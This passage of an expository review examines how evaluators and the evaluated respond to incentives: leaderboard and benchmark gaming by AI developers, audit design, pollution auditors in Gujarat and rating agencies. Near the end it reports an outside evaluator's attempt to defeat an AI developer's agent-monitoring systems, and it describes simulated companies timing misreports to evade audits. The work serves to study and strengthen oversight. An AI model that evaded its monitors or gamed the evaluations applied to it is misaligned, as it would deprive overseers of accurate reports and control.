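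To measure how easily each item could be improved, Haupt and colleagues compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, at a median cost of about $8,500. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35% (median about $104,000), and more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for 14% (median about $250,000). They conclude that plain averages steer developers towards skills that fine-tuning improves cheaply, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. But their formula doesn't guarantee a reduction, because when items are equally valuable and equally noisy, it gives more weight to the cheaper ones. In the two-item example, the developer improves the easier item four times as much as the other under equal weights, and 6.4 times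 as much under the best weights.

The audit also found that some tests are much noisier than others. Adjusted for difficulty, scores on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, varied about three times as much between training runs as scores on MMLU's exam-style questions. One likely reason is that HellaSwag's wrong answers were meant to look plausible to weak models, so a small change in the model can change its answer.

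These measurements are rough. The models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of leading systems, and larger models might be more or less sensitive to chance. The survey covered only workers, which leaves out scientists, students, consumers and everyone with an interest in safety. The result for mathematics therefore reflects which activities workers want help with and does not show that mathematical ability has little value. The audit also ranks items on each measure separately and does not compute a set of best weights. It is most useful for identifying items to re-examine.

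### Does a common ranking make models alike?

If every developer chases the same score, their models might end up with the same strengths and weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model of developers who divide their investment between several skills and want to beat one another as often as possible.

In one version, two developers compete in coding and writing, which count equally. Investing x in a skill raises it by log(1 + x) and costs x/18. If both developers are equally good at improving both skills, each invests 1.25 in each skill, and their models are identical. If instead one developer's investment in writing produces only a quarter as much improvement, and the same is true of the other's investment in coding, each invests 1 in its stronger skill and nothing in the other. A little more investment in the stronger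 skill would then just cover its cost, while the same amount in the weaker skill would cover only half.

In this example, developers still specialise completely as long as investment in the weaker skill is at most half as productive as investment in the stronger one. Each developer wins half of its comparisons whether or not they specialise, but specialists spend 60% less, so they avoid some of the wasteful competition.

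Developers that invest in different things can still produce similar models. In another of the paper's examples, writing counts for more than coding, and each developer has its own efficient way to improve writing. Their investments differ, but their models end up with almost the same mix of writing and coding ability.

Raman and colleagues studied what happens in practice using data from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

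After adjusting for overall strength and for how high scores run in each category, the researchers found little sign that developers' models shared a common profile of strengths. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's formed a different cluster. Developers improved more where they were further behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next release. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%.

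The models have therefore become closer in quality but not interchangeable, although developers' profiles grew more similar late in the period. The data do not show that the leaderboard caused these changes. Developers might also catch up by learning one another's methods, and they would have reasons to fix their weaknesses even without a published ranking.

### Training on the test

A developer can also climb a leaderboard by training its model on the benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a benchmark a model would need to train on to reach first place. They repeat the calculation for each model on a leaderboard, and assume that training on a subject or task gives the model a perfect score there and changes nothing else. The table shows how many subjects or tasks a typical model would need on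 MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of subjects against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of models matched or beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

When a benchmark averages scores across subjects, a developer can make up for small deficits in every subject with large gains in a few. A model that trails the leader by 10 points in each of 57 subjects needs 570 more points in total to catch up. If perfect marks in its worst subjects would add 50 points each, 12 subjects are enough. When the benchmark instead counts the share of models beaten in each subject, raising a mark from 40% to 100% earns no more than narrowly beating every rival, so the developer has to win in many more subjects.

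The typical model is some way from first place, and the temptation is probably greatest for models already close to it. Three of the 22 models on the MMLU leaderboard could have reached first place with five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, compared with one when ranked by the share of models beaten. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of subjects that takes the least effort is computationally hard in general when the benchmark counts models beaten. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

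Counting how many other models a model beats also has a drawback, because the result depends on which models are on the list. HELM, a benchmark project that used this method, switched to average scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard partly for that reason. The figures in the table may also overstate the benefit of cheating, because in practice training on leaked questions may help only partly and may harm performance elsewhere.

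Developers can get some of the same benefit without using the actual questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a suspicion that developers reach high scores on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks.

It is unclear how common any of this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable models looked on benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score and on those for which none had. Models should look more capable on the first group if developers tailor them to the benchmarks they advertise or publish only flattering results. The difference was not statistically significant compared with random splits of the benchmarks. This is evidence against large, widespread distortions, but the test could easily miss a few badly affected benchmarks, and it would miss tailoring to a benchmark that developers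 never mention in public.

### Submitting many versions

A developer can also enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

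Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 27 identical models would therefore be about 13 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 identical models, so Arena's estimate is plausible if the effect comes from luck alone.

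Even a small effect matters when models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly objected that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, so the votes gave no evidence of a difference in quality. But four other models ranked between the two copies, and many readers look only at the rank.

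Choosing the best version can be useful when the versions really differ, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version users vote for may be good mainly at winning votes. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard separately.

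Private testing also gives a developer more users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The platform points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Models' scores on ArenaHard and Arena are highly correlated, but this might not hold for a model trained specifically for one of them. The experiment is good evidence that developers can tailor a model to one kind of question, but weaker evidence of how far a model could rise on Arena itself.

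Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that the developer had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes reduce the advantage that came from luck. If the platform combines 3,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, the 13 points shrink to between 6 and 7. The new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring the model to voters.

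The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* require developers who want a score at launch from pre-release testing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. The platform also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. But it has not adopted their main recommendation, which was to publish every score. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately.

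Publishing every score would not remove the incentive to submit copies. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that near-identical models can improve a developer's best rank even when all of them are public. If two developers each submit one model and the models are equally good, each developer has a one-in-two chance of coming first. If one of them adds a copy, it has two of the three models and its chance rises to two in three.

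Their remedy requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes produce a different order, all the affected models receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked the first copy above the second. If the first scores 1,069 and the second 1,052, nothing changes. If the first scores 1,052 and the second 1,069, both get 1,052. Cohere's best score is the first copy's own score in both cases, so the second copy adds almost nothing. A copy can still slightly affect rivals' scores, but Hays and colleagues prove that the possible gain shrinks as the number of votes grows.

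### What repeated scores give away

A developer can fit its model to a test without seeing the questions, by submitting answers repeatedly. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses and sees each sheet's score. She flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote of the sheets. Her final sheet will get about 79% of this test right, but only 50% of a fresh one. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines this information.

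Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far. Most random submissions then reveal almost nothing. The test size needed for k submissions grows only with log k, rather than with √k as it does when the evaluator has to give an accurate score for every submission. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the test size needed with the Ladder, but multiplies it by ten when every submission gets an accurate score. Developers who ignore all but clear improvements in score get much the same protection without a formal rule.

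Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria, such as coding, reasoning and safety. Users weigh these differently, so there are many ways to be best, and many more submissions count as improvements. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows with log k, but it increases exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number is proportional to log k, the test size has to grow with √k, and the benefit of publishing only improvements disappears.

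They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two existing models, and the attacker combined the most promising rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score. The other revealed a submission's results on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. In 48.5% of trials with the overall-score version and 95.2% with the task-results version, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking. On HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%.

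These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and ordinary development may be much safer. When researchers collected new test images for vision benchmarks, absolute scores shifted, but models that had improved on the old tests mostly kept their lead. A review of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting. But these reassuring results come mainly from benchmarks with a single score, and Allouah and Duchi warn against applying them to benchmarks that report many.

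Publishing fewer details would make a benchmark last longer, but users would find it harder to choose the model that suits them. Developers would also get less guidance, which accounted for nearly all of the benefit of feedback in the logo contests. Requiring a larger improvement before publishing anything is a partial compromise, although too large a margin would leave real progress unreported. On another of the four benchmarks, a margin of half a percentage point cut false winners from 93% to 67% with task results and from 56% to 8% with the overall score.

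### Influence over what counts

Small changes in a definition can change what a score rewards. Until September 2026, Arena's leaderboard for AI agents measured "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. The new measure covers every turn that can be judged, so it also rewards avoiding mistakes.

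Developers have good reason to care about how a benchmark weights its tasks. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding and writing. One developer's model scores 90 in coding and 60 in writing, and a rival's model scores 60 in coding and 90 in writing, so both average 75. If coding counts for 60% instead of 50%, the first model gets 78 and the rival's gets 72, though neither model has changed.

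*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that can pay to shift a benchmark's weights towards its own strengths. The firm has more to gain when scores affect its sales, reputation or treatment by regulators, and when the benchmark's designer is easier to influence. It can shift the weights without openly changing them, by persuading the designer to include one kind of question, leave out another or retire an inconvenient test. The paper shows that firms have a motive to do this but does not measure how often they act on it.

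AI developers can have close ties to the organisations that make benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and that OpenAI and the organisation that made it kept their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose favourable questions or broke its promise, but people who first saw o3's score could not take the connection into account.

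Independent benchmarks are also expensive to maintain. As models improve, they all solve the easy questions, so only the hardest ones still separate the best models. Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can write such questions. They cite pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium there was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data show that this kind of expertise is scarce, but they come from a firm that sells it and cover expert tasks in general, not just writing benchmark questions.

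A private organisation that pays for good questions captures only part of their value, since regulators, customers and rival developers can also use the results. It will therefore invest too little, and developers can then fund benchmarks themselves. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or shared funding, with designers who are independent of the firms they assess. They also recommend keeping the live questions secret so that nobody can train on them, but publishing how the designers choose, check and retire them. Even with secret questions, benchmarks need to limit repeated submissions, because a developer can learn about the questions from its scores.

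## What keeps an auditor honest and a developer responsive?

Evaluators have interests of their own. A benchmark's designer may depend on money from the developers it assesses. An employer can avoid paying a bonus by underrating good work, and a supervisor can overrate poor work to avoid an argument. In most of the models so far, though, the evaluator reports what it sees or keeps to an announced rule.

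### When only the evaluator can judge

Economists call an evaluation subjective when it rests on an impression that nobody else can verify. Suppose effort costs an employee 1 and raises his chance of good work from 1/4 to 3/4. A bonus of 2 for good work is just enough to motivate him. If everyone could see the quality, the employer would pay 1.5 on average. But if the employer alone can judge it, she saves 2 by calling good work poor. The employee expects this, so he doesn't make the effort.

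*Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) remedies this by making the employer pay the same amount whatever she reports. She sets aside 2 at the start. The employee gets the money if she reports good work, and a third party, such as a charity, gets it if she doesn't. She gains nothing by lying, so he can trust her report and he works. But she now pays 2 every time, and a quarter of the money goes to a third party who contributed nothing, which is why economists call this "money burning". Lang (2023) quotes MacLeod's conclusion that no contract can draw out subjective information if everything the employer pays goes to the employee.

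When a rating is low, the difference between the pay for a high rating and the pay for a low one is wasted. MacLeod therefore finds that pay should vary less than it would if outsiders could check the results. Discrimination in this setting lowers people's performance as well as their pay, so a study that compares the pay of equally good performers will miss part of the harm.

Firms rarely pay third parties in this way, but they often dismiss people after a bad review. Dismissal can also make the review believable, because the employer loses a worker she might have preferred to keep. MacLeod's scheme also fails if the employer dislikes conflict, even slightly. It leaves her equally well off whether she reports good or bad work, so she would report good work every time to avoid an argument, and the employee would again have no reason to make an effort.

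### Why managers use only two grades

In a large firm, the manager who rates a worker doesn't pay his bonus. *Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) studies how such a manager uses ratings. The firm cannot tie her pay to the ratings she gives, because she would then choose whichever rating paid her most. But she benefits when the worker tries harder, since good team results help her career. She therefore uses the ratings to motivate him as strongly as she can, at the firm's expense.

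Suppose a firm pays 0, 1 or 2 for poor, fair or good work. Before the worker decides whether to make an effort, the manager tells him how she will rate his work.

| Manager's impression | Chance if he works | Chance if he is idle | Pay under honest ratings | Pay under her ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

With honest ratings, working raises the worker's average pay by 0.7. If the rater grades fair work as good, working raises it by 0.8, so she prefers to do that. The firm's wage bill then rises from 1.4 to 1.8, and nobody gets the middle grade. Castro-Pires proves that the firm gains nothing from using more than two grades.

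The manager is more lenient when the team's output is high. If output is almost conclusive evidence of effort, she gives a good rating after high output and a bad one after low output, regardless of what else she saw. Her rating then adds no information beyond output, so the firm shouldn't use it. The firm can also gain by limiting what she sees, because this can stop her from being too generous when output is high and too harsh when it is low. If her impressions are unreliable, the firm does better by having her rank the workers against one another.

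Castro-Pires cites a review of personnel data in which managers at several firms concentrated their ratings on a few points of the scale, often only two. This fits the model, but managers who just wanted to avoid complaints could produce a similar pattern.

### What later reviewers leave of the first worker's effort

Often several people revise a piece of work before anyone judges it. For example, an analyst recommends an investment and a series of colleagues then confirm or overturn her advice. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, asks how the firm can still reward the analyst for careful work. Let S be the chance that a correct first report leads to a correct final decision, and R the chance that the reviewers repair a wrong one. Suppose effort raises the analyst's accuracy from 60% to 80%. It then raises the chance of a correct final decision by

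0.2 × (S − R),

and the chance that the final decision agrees with her report by

0.2 × (S + R − 1).

If effort costs her 0.3, the firm needs these bonuses to motivate her:

| Kind of review | S | R | Bonus for a correct final decision | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers copy the first report | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | No bonus works |
| Weak review | 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Strong review | 0.95 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

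Strong reviewers correct most mistakes, so the final decision is nearly as good when the analyst has been lazy, and it reveals little about her effort. But a report that reviewers leave unchanged is probably a careful one. If reviewers fix more than half of wrong reports, a bonus for agreement between her report and the final decision costs less than a bonus for a correct final decision, as long as both reward effort. If the firm has kept her report and later learns the truth, it should ignore the reviewers and pay her for having been right, which takes a bonus of only 1.5.

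Ye assumes that the analyst reports what her investigation found. If she could choose what to report, a bonus for agreement would tempt her to say what she expects the reviewers to believe, much as the workers in Prendergast's model slant their reports towards the boss's view.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor has a stronger reason to favour the party it assesses when that party can hire someone else. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to measure the factory's emissions three times a year and report them to the state regulator.

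Auditors who filed false reports could officially lose their licence, but factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees. They paid about 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. For two years, about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

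- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

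Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, although the table shows that some misreporting continued.

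Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement cannot simply be due to more honest firms joining the new scheme, and the change in incentives is the best explanation.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, though the size of the effect is uncertain because it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain why, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders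 to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the money mattered, but something else could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A one-in-five chance of being checked can deter lying if the penalty is large enough, as in the audit inequality. But if factories could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory.

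The new system cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

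### Who should pay for a rating?

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict of interest when the companies whose debt they rate pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

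Having investors pay should reduce this bias, but Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025), in *Motivational and informational financial ratings*, find another drawback. In their model, a founder works to improve his company but might have to sell his shares early. Investors can already work out how much effort to expect from him, so they will pay only for information about the company's underlying quality. A rating designed for them therefore ignores his effort, so working harder doesn't raise the price he would get for his shares.

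A founder who buys the rating himself prefers one that reflects both effort and quality. He has a reason to work if the share price will respond to his effort, and traders would ignore a rating that contained no information about quality. In the earlier example with separate measures of ability and effort, investors would buy only the measure of ability, and the rating would produce no effort instead of 0.75. The founder in this model would still make some effort, because he may end up keeping his shares.

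The agency will nevertheless sell ratings to investors if they can easily profit from private information, or if the founder rarely needs to sell early. Once investors have their own rating, a public rating that also reflects effort may not last, because traders who already know the company's quality would ignore it. Environmental ratings could have the same flaw, since a rating that measures a company's exposure to climate change for investors may give its managers no reason to pollute less.

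The model assumes that the agency reports accurately no matter who pays, so it leaves out bias. Charging investors has a drawback in the model, but this doesn't show that charging companies is better overall. A central fund like Gujarat's could avoid both bias and this drawback if whoever runs it also chooses measures that reward effort.

### Safety work where the auditor looks

Even an honest auditor can see some harms more clearly than others, and an AI developer may neglect the harms that are harder to see. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor who receives statistics about an AI system, such as how often it wrongly flags people from different groups. To protect the people in the data, the audit adds random noise to each statistic. A fixed privacy budget limits total accuracy, so less noise in one statistic means more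 in another. The auditor also has limited capacity to follow up on findings.

Multiplying a statistic's accuracy by its share of the follow-up gives a score between 0 and 1, which we can call its visibility. The developer chooses its safety work to minimise

visibility × remaining harm, summed over all harms, plus the cost of the work.

In one example, three kinds of harm are equal in size, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. The auditor wants to reduce what Burnat and Davidson call the observability gap, in which remaining harms count for more if they matter more or are less visible.

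| | Equal attention to all three | Most attention to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the first harm | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Visibility of each other harm | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| First harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each other harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

When the auditor concentrates on the first harm, the developer moves its safety work to that harm and does less about the other two, like the teacher who dropped creative thinking for basic skills. The observability gap falls by 17%, but total harm falls by only 5%. Most of the improvement in the auditor's score therefore comes from seeing more of the important harm rather than preventing harm.

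Burnat and Davidson also wrote a procedure that searches for a better audit, taking the developer's response into account. Compared with dividing attention equally, it reduced the observability gap by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. In the second case, it also did 13–20% better than dividing attention according to importance. All these results come from simulated developers that respond perfectly to an announced audit. Burnat and Davidson don't claim that anyone runs such audits on AI systems yet, and nobody has tested whether real developers would respond this way.

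### Checking the same developer repeatedly

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release, so auditors may check the same company many times. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this over 12 rounds. In each round the company reports a rate r, based on n cases. If the auditor checks that round, it flags the report when r differs from the truth by more than

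1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

Suppose the true rate is about 50% and the company always adds 5 points when reporting it. With 1,000 cases, the auditor allows a difference of about 3 points, so the first check catches the company. With 100 cases, the auditor allows almost 10 points, so it never flags the exaggeration, even if it checks every round. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases would stop companies from using small samples to hide exaggeration, but it would also flag a company that really has few cases to report.

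Companies can also exploit the timing of audits. In one simulation, the auditor checked 4 of the 12 rounds and announced in advance which ones. The company reported honestly in those rounds and exaggerated in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. Burnat and Davidson then kept the randomly chosen rounds secret and tested two simple strategies for the company, exaggerating in every round and exaggerating only in rounds it guessed would not be checked. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

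An auditor can instead start with occasional checks and switch to checking every round after the first suspicious gap. Against a company that always exaggerated, this approach allowed half as much misreporting in unchecked rounds as regular checks did. But a company that knew the dates of the initial checks could report honestly on those dates, so the auditor never switched to checking every round.

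These simulations show how particular tricks get past particular rules, but not which tricks a real company would choose, because the simulated companies follow fixed strategies and have nothing to gain or lose. The simulated auditor also learns the exact truth whenever it checks.

An auditor can keep its inspection dates secret and still announce how much it will check. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model an auditor who tests whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI model on request. Thorough removal makes the AI model worse, so the company is tempted to do less than it should. Lin and colleagues find that auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor announces how intensively it will inspect, because the announcement commits it to doing so.

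They also find that the auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. With more data to remove, the company deletes less thoroughly, which makes its failure easier to detect. Fewer inspections are therefore not evidence of better compliance.

### How outsiders evaluate AI developers now

Much outside evaluation of leading AI developers depends on the developers' consent. METR (2026), a non-profit AI evaluation organisation, published a review in March for which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and let him question its staff. He found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)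 also relied partly on models and information that participating companies shared.

OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, and the British government funds UK AISI. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

Developers may also influence what the public learns. Apollo Research's findings about Astra, for example, appeared in OpenAI's own system card. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text.

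The party being assessed has more power under these arrangements than under Gujarat's reformed system. An evaluator that takes no money still needs access, and a developer that dislikes its findings need not invite it back, so access can create the same conflict of interest as a fee. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI for an investigation of the company's agents. The data it received at first were too limited, and OpenAI invited it back twice to examine more, though METR could not have required the company to do so.

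Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy, because few organisations have the necessary skills and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Back-checks might be easier to introduce. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, if the developer gave it the same access.

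An invited review can still lead to changes, as the fixes that followed METR's review at Anthropic show. Gujarat's dirtiest factories risked penalties from a regulator, but METR cannot punish a developer. A developer that ignores METR's findings mainly risks damage to its reputation and harm from the problems the review uncovered.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, but an evaluator may need some of it. Staff who are unsure what they may share have a reason to say less. Developers and evaluators could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, on what staff may disclose and through which channels.
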